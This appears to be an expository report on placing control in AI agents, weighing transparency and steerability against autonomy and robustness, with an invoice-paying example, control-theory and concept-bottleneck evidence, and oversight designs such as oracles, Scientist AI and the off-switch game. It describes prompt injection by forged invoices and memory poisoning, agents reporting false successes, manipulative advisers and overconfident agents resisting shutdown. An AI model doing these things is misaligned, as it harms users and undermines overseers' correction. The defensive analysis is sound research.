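# Transparency and Steerability versus Autonomy and Robustness in AI Agent Design

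## The four properties and where control sits in an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on something outside itself, for instance by searching files, sending messages, changing records or moving a robot arm. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, and use ordinary software to turn that text into actions. The field has no agreed definition beyond this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", is about how little the user has to do, whereas Anthropic's is about which part of the system is in charge, since it requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools.

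Designers can give a decision to a person, write it as a rule in code, or leave it to the trained network, whose inner workings people cannot yet read with much confidence. A common view is that decisions made outside the network are easier to inspect and correct, which makes the agent more transparent and steerable, while decisions made inside it allow more autonomy and more robustness when conditions change. Whether this tradeoff is real depends a good deal on how one defines the four properties, because all four terms are less precise than they seem.

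### Model, runtime and symbolic interface

The model (the trained network) takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it cannot do anything else, such as open a file or retain information between calls. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), its only memory across steps is what the surrounding software puts back into its input.

That surrounding software is the runtime, which the literature also calls the harness, scaffold or wrapper. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it by four conditions. It must have a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; tools through which the model can perceive and alter its surroundings; some management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as a spending limit or a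 check on the result. Each condition is justified by what happens without it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot act on its surroundings. Without management of the input, old observations accumulate and make the useful ones harder to find. Without an independent control, the system can still act, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reports, and agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

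In a typical turn of the loop, the runtime assembles an input from the user's goal, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes its reasoning and then a request, such as to look up a purchase order. The runtime parses the request, checks whether the rules allow it, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, credit an early system called ReAct with making this alternation explicit.

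The request passes from model to runtime through a symbolic interface, where control information has to take a discrete, readable form. In the simplest case, the request is a typed call, which names an operation and its arguments. Zhu and Cai consider such calls the most legible way for an agent to act, since the receiving service can authenticate the caller, check the arguments and record the request. A mouse click carries much less information. A log of clicks shows where the pointer was, so the reader has to infer each click's purpose.

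An agent's behaviour therefore depends on the whole system, not the model alone. Zhu and Cai write this system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment it acts on, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing H can change what the system achieves even when the weights of M stay the same, so a claim that a model is steerable is incomplete unless it also specifies H, E and U.

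### What needs controlling

Whatever the design, a handful of control functions have to sit somewhere:

- setting the goal, including what counts as having finished
- planning, or breaking the goal into steps
- choosing each action
- remembering what happened and what matters later
- granting permission for actions with consequences
- stopping
- recovering when a step fails

In this report, control is external when people or ordinary software carry out a function, and learned when the trained network does. Older designs such as belief-desire-intention systems kept nearly every function on this list in hand-written code. In current agents, each function can move between external and learned control separately. For example, *AgentLoop* (2026) finds that existing agents stop in three ways: on a fixed budget, at a boundary that someone set in a workflow, or when the model judges that the job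 is done. With a fixed budget, anyone can see the latest point at which the agent will stop, though it may stop one step short of finishing. The model's judgment can fit the case at hand, but it isn't written down anywhere people can look it up.

### Four properties, one of them double

Transparency is how well an overseer can tell what the agent is doing and why. One way to measure it is to give overseers the records of many runs, some containing a known deviation from the task, and count how often they catch the deviation and how often they raise a false alarm. Their judgments have to be checked against what the agent actually did, because a record full of fluent explanation may please readers while misleading them. This is presumably why Zhu and Cai reserve the word "verifiable" for success, compliance and side effects that someone can check from evidence outside the model's own account.

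Steerability is how reliably an overseer can change or stop what the agent does. One candidate measure is control lag, which *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines as the number of steps between the detection of an anomaly and the arrival of a corrective signal at the model. The paper treats this lag as a property of the runtime that a better model does not improve. That is true only because the definition excludes how the model responds to the signal. A fuller measure would add the share of corrections that change the agent's behaviour as the overseer intended.

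Autonomy is how much the agent decides and carries out without a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and an agent with little autonomy as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, meets a risky situation or needs consent. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five roles and traces the idea of grading autonomy to Sheridan and Verplank's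 scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely, which is much older than language models.

Zhu and Cai object to any single scale because what an agent may do, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions reach the world can each vary independently, and none of them measures the agent's competence. The objection seems right, and it limits the usefulness of the user-role scale, which measures how much people have delegated to the agent. That could be far more than the agent can handle.

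Robustness covers two properties that need separating from the start. Robustness to disturbance means keeping up performance when conditions change or steps fail, with nobody trying to cause trouble. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure one part of it by running a set of tasks normally, running them again with injected faults such as tools that time out, and taking the ratio of the two success rates:

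R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

Here Acc_0 is the success rate under normal conditions and Acc_fault is the rate with faults. An agent scores one if faults do not affect its success rate and zero if they make it fail every task. The same ratio works for other disturbances, such as renamed fields or a rephrased instruction. Because the score is a ratio, a poor agent also scores one if the disturbance makes it no worse. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, since they want to measure reliability separately from raw ability, but it means that the score cannot show how much an interface reduces capability.

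Robustness to manipulation means keeping to the intended task when someone feeds the agent hostile input. Rabanser and colleagues do not study such attacks. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets the agent to do something its user never authorised. Lassiter and Bent give the example of moving money out of the user's bank account. One of the tests they list, AgentDojo, measures how often the attacker's goal succeeds and how well the agent does its real task with and without an attack. Task performance matters because an agent that refused to do anything would score well if the test measured only how often attacks succeed.

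The same design decision can increase one kind of robustness and reduce the other. Suppose a runtime accepts payment requests only in one strict format. If a software update renames a field, the request fails, so the strict format makes the agent less robust to disturbance. But it also gives an attacker fewer ways to turn a sentence in a document into a payment, and it gives the runtime a fixed place to refuse one. Readable text is not protective in itself, because hostile instructions enter as free text.

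Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, argue that memory, tools and long plans each open a new route for attack, for example by planting a false entry in memory that distorts later tasks. If so, an agent may lose robustness to manipulation as it gains autonomy, even though the usual framing groups the two together. They also argue that external safeguards will not be enough and that agents should reason about risk themselves. This may be correct, but the architecture they offer is a proposal, and a defence inside the network adds to what an overseer cannot easily inspect.

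### The Cartesian cut

The idea of tying these properties to the location of control comes from *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, April 2026). The paper calls external control exogenous and learned control endogenous, and it names the boundary between model and runtime the Cartesian cut, by analogy with Descartes' division of mind from body. The name can be confused with an older use of "Cartesian" in alignment theory. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* uses the word for an agent wholly separate from its environment, with sensory information and motor outputs crossing between them, whereas the Cartesian cut runs between parts of the agent itself.

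They describe three designs. A bounded service keeps the cut strong and moves control outward, so the system advises, plans or checks while people keep the authority to act. In a modular agent, which they call a Cartesian agent, the model acts through a runtime across a symbolic interface, so control is mixed. An integrated agent moves control inward and learns perception, memory, choice and action together, with few readable boundaries between them.

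The case for the middle design has two parts. Human text comes from people controlling things and contains their procedures, corrections and solutions, so a model trained on it begins with a good idea of how to break down a task. A readable interface then lets developers log, limit and block what the model does. The drawback is that anything relevant to control has to pass through a narrow channel of text. Internalising control would remove that channel and, Sainburg and Weinreb expect, make the agent better at adapting to disturbance, but it would also remove the points where an outsider can look in or intervene. The claim is therefore that internalising control trades transparency and steerability for autonomy and robustness.

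Sainburg and Weinreb contrast language-model agents with brains. Brains evolved to regulate behaviour, and prediction is one way they do it. The circuits that predict, select actions and move muscles exchange signals continuously without first putting them into words. Language-model agents began as text predictors, and engineers added control later. Sainburg and Weinreb do not conclude that agents should become more like brains.

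The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Its three designs are regions of a continuum, and it leaves open which region will prevail. According to the paper, there would be less reason to move control inward if modular agents came to perform robustly over long tasks regardless of the details of their runtime. Less oversight would be lost if people found ways to constrain and audit integrated agents that kept pace with their autonomy. Both conditions would have to be tested by measurement. The paper mostly uses "robustness" to mean robustness to disturbance, so the effect on robustness to manipulation needs separate evidence.

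Some months earlier, another group, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), had drawn much the same distinction in *Beyond Pipelines*. They contrast pipeline-based agents, in which handwritten logic organises planning, tool use and memory, with model-native agents, in which the model has learned to do these things. They write π for the model's policy, its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A pipeline-based agent's action is f(π), where f is the handwritten logic that constrains and reworks the model's output. A model-native agent has no f, so its policy is simply π. They credit pipelines with modularity and some interpretability but fault them as rigid and brittle. The similarity between the two groups' descriptions mildly supports the distinction, but it doesn't measure the trade-off.

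The two accounts differ on training. For Sang and colleagues, a model that has learned when to call its tools is well on the way to being model-native. For Sainburg and Weinreb, it is still a modular agent if permissions, memory formats and stopping rules stay in the runtime, because their distinction concerns how the system runs, not how the model learned. They concede that the distinction can weaken even when the interface stays in place, because training on the outcomes of tool use teaches the model its own habits of stopping and recovering. A readable tool call shows what the agent requested but may show little about where the decision came from.

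### One job under three designs

Suppose a company wants to pay its supplier invoices. Each invoice has to match an order and a delivery, and the right amount has to reach the right account by the due date. All three designs can do this job, but they differ in who or what performs each function.

| Control function | Bounded service | Modular agent | Integrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Finance manager | Finance manager, in written instructions | Finance manager, with learned habits filling the gaps |
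| Planning | Clerk, using the system's suggestions | Model, as text in the log | Network, with no written plan |
| Choosing actions | Clerk | Model, by requesting tool calls | Network, as clicks and keystrokes |
| Remembering | Clerk and the accounting records | Database that the runtime reads and writes | Network's internal state, plus what is on the screen |
| Granting permission | Clerk, for each payment | Runtime rules, with the manager above a set amount | Network's learned sense of when to ask, within the bank's limits |
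| Stopping | Clerk | Runtime, at the end of the queue or the budget | Network, with an off switch for the manager |
| Recovering | Clerk | Runtime retries, then refers the case to the clerk | Network |

The integrated column describes a design further along the continuum than most office software today. The most similar systems are agents that operate a screen, such as UI-TARS, which Sang and colleagues describe as having learned to predict low-level actions directly from what the screen shows. Even with these agents, some control stays external, because the bank enforces its own limits regardless of what the network has learned.

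Suppose an update to the accounting software renames the field for the supplier's number. The bounded service may return a blank instead of the match, and the clerk notices and looks it up. The modular agent's call fails, and unless the runtime passes the model a usable error message, the agent retries the same call until it gives up and leaves the invoice for the clerk. An integrated agent with experience of many different screens might find the renamed field much as a person would. It might also type into the wrong field, and the log would then contain no failed call to reveal the mistake.

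A different problem arises if someone forges an invoice with a line saying that the supplier has changed banks. The bounded service might repeat the new details in its recommendation, and the clerk might approve them. Whether the integrated agent accepts them depends on its training. In the modular agent, much depends on which inputs the payment tool accepts. If the tool takes only a supplier's number and the runtime looks up the account in an approved list, there is no field for the forged account number, so the forged line can't redirect the money. If the tool takes any account number the model supplies, the payment can go to the forger, although the log will contain a readable record of it.

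## Why a readable interface can cost capability, and when it does not

A payment tool that pays only approved suppliers keeps out forgers, but it also stops the agent from paying a genuine supplier who isn't on the list yet. Any format strict enough for software to check will rule out some actions, including a few useful ones. How much capability an agent loses depends on the task, and on some tasks it may lose none or even gain some.

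### The best policy that fits the interface

Write Π for all the policies an agent could follow, Π_I for the ones it can carry out through a given interface, and J(π) for the average performance of a policy π. Every policy in Π_I is also in Π, so

max J(π) over Π_I ≤ max J(π) over Π

The two sides are equal exactly when the interface can express at least one of the best policies overall. A chess program that has to write its moves in standard notation loses no capability, since the notation covers every legal move. A program that could steer a bicycle only with the words "left", "right" and "straight" would lose a good deal, since good steering needs the angles in between.

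The behaviour tree, used in robotics, is a less artificial example. It is a branching diagram that tries actions in a set order and moves on depending on whether each one succeeds, fails or is still running. Engineers like these trees because they can read, test and reuse each branch separately. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, worked out which ways of choosing actions such trees cannot reproduce. One example is a controller for a solar-powered drone, which, by their measure, does not break down into simple enough parts for any behaviour tree to reproduce it. They represent it with a more permissive kind of diagram, and they show that an engineer who replaces one module of a verified diagram only has to check the new module. Behaviour trees therefore exclude a useful controller, but engineers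 can build it with the other diagram and still verify it.

The inequality is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish much. The gap between its two sides (call it Δ) might be zero or very large. The inequality also compares the best possible policies, whereas a real agent follows whatever policy its training found. It assumes, too, that the interface only takes options away. If a developer adds a database along with the interface, a fair comparison would give the unrestricted agent the same database.

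### Bandwidth and delay

Control theory gives a more precise version of the worry. Some systems drift further and further from where they should be unless something corrects them, as a broom does when someone balances it on a palm. In a linear system, the error is a combination of independent patterns, or modes, and each mode i is multiplied by a fixed factor λ_i at every step. The mode is unstable if |λ_i| is greater than one. The data-rate theorem says that a controller that learns about the system through a channel carrying R bits per step can stabilise it only if

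R > Σ log2|λ_i|, summed over the unstable modes

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general forms of the result to Tatikonda and Mitter, and the versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans, among others. The result holds because the range of possible states grows by a factor of |λ| between messages. A message of R bits can distinguish at most 2^R cases, so it can shrink that range by a factor of at most 2^R. If |λ| is greater than 2^R, the range keeps growing, and no controller can keep track of the system, however it is designed.

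The required rates can be low. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) studied a single error that grows by a factor a each step, with random disturbances added. They proved that a controller that receives one of a fixed set of messages each step needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 possible messages, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down. If the growth factor is at least one but less than two, a single bit per step is enough. Most of the time, the bit gives only the direction of the error. Occasionally it indicates whether the error has left its expected range, and if so, the controller widens the range until it contains the error again. Nair and Evans had already shown that log2 a bits per step are enough on average if the messages can vary in length.

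Suppose an error grows 5% per step at 50 steps a second. It doubles about every 0.28 seconds, which is fast by the standards of a language-model agent. The theorem requires log2 1.05, or about 0.07 bits per step, which is roughly 3.5 bits a second. A token (the word fragment in which language models write) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 16.6 bits, so text at one token a second has more than enough capacity.

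If each correction arrives two seconds (100 steps) late, an error of one centimetre grows to 1.3 metres before it is corrected, because 1.05^100 is about 131. New disturbances also add up during the delay. If no single disturbance exceeds B, the one-bit scheme without delay keeps the error within about 2.1B in the long run. With a two-second delay, even a controller with unlimited bandwidth could have an error of about 2,600B in the worst case, when every disturbance pushes the same way. That is 26 metres if B is one centimetre. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to constant delays, so the number of bits needed doesn't change and the system still counts as stable, in the sense that its error stays bounded on average, even though a 26-metre error would take most vehicles off the road.

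In this example, delay causes trouble long before bandwidth does. I suspect the same holds for many text-based agents, though I infer this from the arithmetic, since the theorem is only about bits.

People face the same problem when they steer. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, model a mountain biker whose error stays put, neither growing nor shrinking, until a correction arrives. The total error in their model is

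max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

Here R is again the number of bits per step, and T is the delay minus any advance warning. The second term falls from 1 at one bit to about 0.03 at five bits, so extra bandwidth soon makes little difference, while each further step of delay adds as much error as the last. Advance warning cancels delay, so a slow controller is fine if the bend in the trail is visible early enough. Bumps come without warning and need a fast response, even a crude one. In a steering game, the error people made with bumps and bends together correlated with the sum of their errors on each alone (0.57). The correlation is moderate, but it is consistent with the idea that a fast reflex handles bumps while a slow planner handles bends.

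Language-model agents show a similar pattern. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested models on six types of video game, first with the game paused while the model chose its move and then with the game running. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, which took half a second, in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev 13.51. Both models read the same text descriptions and chose from the same legal moves, so the text format did not cause GPT-6.1-sol's delay. Speed alone was not enough for a high score either, since no model averaged above 16.62. *ROAR* (2026), a test on multiplayer shooting games, also found that every model scored lower on average under real-time constraints.

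One remedy is to do the slow thinking beforehand. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections while the game was paused, and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no calls to the slower model during play. The instructions are in plain language, so this gain did not require hiding anything from an overseer, although the score still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

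### Variables nobody thought to expose

Even a fast, high-bandwidth channel doesn't help if it omits the variable that matters. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that quantities such as the model's confidence, or how it weighs one action against another, reach the runtime only when the model translates them into language or tool arguments. Designers can add fields for these quantities, but they first have to know which variables good control depends on, and research on how brains handle control offers only partial guidance. A network that learns the whole task can, in principle, find useful variables that nobody has named.

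Suppose the invoice agent is only 60% sure that two similarly named suppliers are the same firm. If the payment tool accepts only "pay" or "skip", the runtime receives no sign of the doubt and cannot send the case to the clerk. The model might mention its doubt in its written reasoning, which would help a person who read the log, but the runtime acts only on the fields it parses. A designer who foresaw the problem could add a confidence field, which would help if the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right.

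This kind of capability loss is hard to see from outside because the agent just looks less able than it is. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats this as a safety problem as well as a performance problem. If a poor interface hides what a model can do, a seemingly minor change to the runtime can produce a large gain in capability that nobody tested for.

### Why a restriction can help

All three arguments describe what a restricted agent cannot do, but an unrestricted agent still has to learn to use its extra freedom. Let e be how far the policy it actually learns falls short of the best policy overall, and let e_I be how far the restricted agent's learned policy falls short of the best one that fits the interface. The capability cost, meaning the unrestricted agent's performance minus the restricted agent's, is then

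capability cost = Δ + e_I − e

The whole expression can be negative even though Δ cannot. With little data, a learner that can represent almost anything may fit chance patterns in its examples, and restricting what it can represent leaves it fewer ways to do so. If the restriction reduces the learning shortfall by more than Δ, the restricted agent performs better.

*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) shows that readable controllers can compete with neural networks. Language models wrote and revised ordinary programs to control 27 simulated tasks, from card games to walking robots, and the finished programs ran without the language model. The best set of programs scored 0.728 on a scale from zero to one, against 0.656 for neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. But the budgets were unequal. The PPO networks had only two layers of 64 units and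 trained for at most a million steps per task, while the language model had a great deal of prior knowledge and took 23 hours, compared with five for the networks. Programs from only five of the ten language models beat PPO. The advantage was also much larger on tasks with discrete actions (0.864 against 0.733) than on continuous control (0.633 against 0.603), roughly as the arguments about restricted choice would predict. The study can't show that readability itself helped.

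Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether accuracy and interpretability conflict at all. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume this conflict without evidence. She reasoned that many models may fit the same data almost equally well, and if enough do, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. The argument is strongest when the inputs are meaningful, such as age or number of missed payments, and weaker when they are raw pixels. It also shows only that a readable model probably exists, and finding it may be difficult.

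A further problem with extending this argument from single predictions to agents is that small differences compound. If failures are independent and each one is fatal, an agent that fails at 0.5% of its steps completes a 100-step task about 61% of the time, while one that fails at 1% completes it about 37% of the time. Two models that perform almost equally well on single decisions may therefore perform very differently on a long task. A readable interface could make up some of the difference by helping people or software catch failures before they become fatal, but measuring that benefit requires comparing whole systems rather than models alone.

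### Concept bottleneck models

The most direct evidence comes from networks that must make their predictions through human-named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a predictor into two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and estimates a list of concepts c, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second, f, predicts the answer y from those estimates alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur estimate can change that one value and see what happens to the answer.

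They tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis severity from knee X-rays (about 36,000 data points), using ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify 200 bird species from about 12,000 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, f learns from the concepts g estimated. In the joint version, both parts learn together, and g can adjust its concepts to improve the final answer.

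| Model | X-ray error (root mean square, grades 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck models' apparent accuracy advantage on X-rays could come from their concept labels, which the ordinary network did not have. The fairer comparison is with the network in the second row, which learned from the same labels but did not have to base its answer on the concepts. Compared with that network, the advantage on X-rays is within the margin of error, and the joint bottleneck misidentifies 3.7 percentage points more of the birds. A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that doctors grade arthritis using the same concepts as the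 X-ray labels, whereas 112 attributes may not capture everything that distinguishes 200 bird species.

The X-ray task also supports the argument about limited data. The sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the examples to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case to explain when this should happen. With k concepts, d input dimensions, and noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, they showed that, as the number of examples grows,

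excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts and 1,000 input dimensions, the bottleneck reduces excess error to at most a tenth if the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the answer. If they are as noisy as the answer, that limit rises to about half. The analysis assumes that the concepts contain everything the answer depends on, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

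On X-rays, replacing just two of the ten concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But the corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a busy radiologist would achieve. A readable label on a value also does not guarantee that an overseer can use the value to steer the model. On birds, the joint bottleneck was the most accurate of the three, but correcting its concepts did not improve its answers. A modified version did respond to corrections, but it misidentified 22.4% of birds before any correction, compared with 19.9% for the original. On X-rays, a joint model that put too little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when given their true values.

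The bottleneck also made the bird models more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck, apparently because a wing colour shared by many species appeared against many backgrounds during training. They call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

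Later work has not settled the dispute. *Chat-CBM* (2025) calls the trade-off well known and says that concept bottlenecks often perform worse than unrestricted models. In its own version, a language model reads the concepts and chooses the answer. It reports better accuracy than traditional bottlenecks, but this does not show that it matches an unrestricted network. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption of the image as the bottleneck. On the classes that the system most often got wrong, adding one concept from the correct class raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points. This shows that the caption influences the answer, but whoever adds the concept has to know the correct class or recognise one of its features.

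These two systems classify images, whereas *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a bottleneck into a language model called Steerling. The bottleneck has more than a hundred thousand concepts, far more than earlier designs of this kind. A vocabulary that large should leave out less of what matters, which might reduce the capability lost to the bottleneck, but nobody can read a hundred thousand concepts at once. The fewer concepts account for a particular output, the more transparent such a model would be.

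One way to recover lost accuracy is to add a side channel that lets the network use information none of the concepts captures. Koh and colleagues discuss this option and its drawback, which is that if someone corrects the bone-spur value, the network may still use its own estimate of the bone spurs from the side channel. An agent that writes out its plan but also carries hidden states from step to step could have the same problem.

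### When the cost should be large, small or negative

A readable interface should reduce capability substantially when a slow model must use it to respond to unpredictable events, such as a walking robot slipping. The loss should also be large when the important quantities have no agreed names, or when there is enough training data for an unrestricted network to learn to use its extra flexibility well. Moving the fast corrections into a separate controller removes much of the delay, but then the readable part of the system no longer shows how the robot keeps its balance.

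A readable interface should reduce an agent's capability only slightly when the task can wait while the agent decides, the available actions are discrete, and the relevant facts already have names. Most office work meets these conditions, although a badly chosen tool format could still hurt performance. Paying invoices fits particularly well, since a payment can usually wait a minute and accountants already have names for the relevant quantities.

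A readable interface is most likely to improve capability when examples are scarce and experts already know which concepts determine the answer, as with the X-rays. It may also do so when an unrestricted network would pick up a misleading pattern that the named concepts exclude. Letting people correct the concepts may improve results further, but only if they are right more often than the model and their corrections change its answer.

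## Bounded services: people keep the decision to act

With a concept bottleneck, a doctor can correct a value halfway through a prediction. In a bounded service, the person comes in later, after the system has proposed something, such as a payment, a diagnosis or a design, but before anyone acts on it. The person judges the proposal, then acts on it or hands it to a narrow tool that does one job. In the invoice example, the clerk judges the proposal and the bank's software is the narrow tool.

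Most of the safety comes from the second step, and a designer can weaken that step without changing the diagram. A clerk who sees only an amount and a supplier's name can do little except trust the recommendation. Showing the order, the delivery note and the account number on file as well gives the clerk a chance to find a mistake. The clerk's influence also depends on what they can send back. Picking one of eight proposals conveys at most three bits (log2 8), very little guidance for a complicated plan. A written objection can convey far more, so people may have more influence over a service that revises its proposals in response to comments than over one that offers a longer list of proposals.

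### Tools, oracles, services and Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the best-known early version of the idea. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* dates it to 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his definition, quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all existing software. If so, a tool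 is also easy to turn into an agent. An assistant that drafts payments, for example, becomes an agent once someone connects it to the bank.

Work on oracle AI is more pessimistic about the system itself. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and they examine ways of confining one that may have goals of its own. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One difficulty is that answers can affect events, so training that rewards accurate predictions also rewards self-fulfilling ones, such as a published forecast that a bank will fail.

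Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a partial remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Each time someone asks a question, a random draw determines whether anyone will read the answer. If nobody reads it, software later scores the answer against the true value. If somebody does, the oracle receives no score. Training therefore rewards only unread answers, so the oracle cannot improve its score by influencing a reader. The scheme works for questions whose answers software can check later, such as next month's copper price, but it can't score an untried plan for entering a new market.

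Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task, including developing new services. Together, they could match the abilities of a general agent without any one of them pursuing broad goals in the world. His account still includes agents, as products with bounded tasks. He counts driving a car as a service, so his category is wider than bounded services and includes systems that act without anyone's approval.

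Drexler's example of engineering design does keep people in charge. A conversational interface turns the client's wishes into an informal description, a second component turns that into technical specifications, and the client revises both. The core of the system then generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Other software screens the results, and people decide what to build. Drexler argues that human oversight adds value here because finding out what the client wants is part of designing. He says a general agent that designed things well would need the same components inside it, but nobody could test them separately.

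Drexler also proposes a remedy for manipulative advice, which is to optimise the adviser for results conditional on the client accepting the plan. Let V(a) be the value of plan a if the client follows it, and q(a) the probability that the client does. An adviser optimised for results alone maximises q(a)V(a), so it can raise its score by making the client more compliant. Under Drexler's remedy, the adviser maximises only V(a). Suppose plan A is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while plan B is worth 7 and has a 90% chance. The adviser that maximises q(a)V(a) scores A at 5 and B at 6.3, so it recommends B, or oversells A until the client's chance of accepting it passes 63%. The adviser that maximises V(a) recommends A and gains nothing by overselling it.

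This still requires good estimates of V(a) for plans that clients turned down, and nobody can observe how those plans would have worked out. Drexler himself warns that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be those that flatter or mislead, much as false news stories often attract the most attention.

Drexler later developed the services idea into what he calls an open agency. Some models generate proposals, others criticise them, people choose, and agents with budgets and deadlines carry out the choice. One very capable model could fill several of these roles.

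*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without having goals in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by weighting those theories by probability, so the answer should be uncertain if plausible theories disagree. The system would also treat a person's statement as something to explain rather than simply accept it. Given a forged invoice with new bank details, it should consider both that the supplier has changed banks and that someone is lying.

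One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another agent's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, develops a cautious version that checks whether any theory that remains plausible predicts a high probability of harm, rather than averaging over every theory. This gives some protection when the average is wrong, if the true theory is among the plausible ones. When data are scarce, many theories remain plausible, so the guardrail may block many harmless actions. The larger proposal depends on doing this kind of inference accurately about the real world, which is much harder than in a small test problem.

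### When deferring pays

Asking a person for approval takes time, and the person may be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a machine still does better by asking. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth zero, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Without asking, the robot can expect at best max(E[U], 0). If it waits for a person who knows U and always chooses correctly, it can expect E[max(U, 0)].

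The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the person can allow the good actions and stop the bad ones, while the robot has to treat them all alike. Deferring gains nothing if the robot is certain whether U is positive. The game thus connects steerability with uncertainty, since a robot that is overconfident about what people want has no incentive to leave the off switch alone.

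Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. An agent that acts alone gains 9 − 2 = 7 on average, and a perfect reviewer raises that to 9. If the reviewer instead errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the average becomes 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. Deferring to the reviewer therefore beats acting alone only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Any value lost to the review itself lowers that limit.

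The limit depends heavily on how good the agent is:

| Share of actions that are good | Average when acting alone | Average with a perfect reviewer | Reviewer's error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A reviewer accurate enough to help today's agent could therefore make a better agent's results worse. Review is more useful when bad actions do more harm. If a bad action by a 90% reliable agent loses 90 instead of 20, the agent gains nothing on average by acting alone, and review helps as long as the reviewer is wrong less than half the time.

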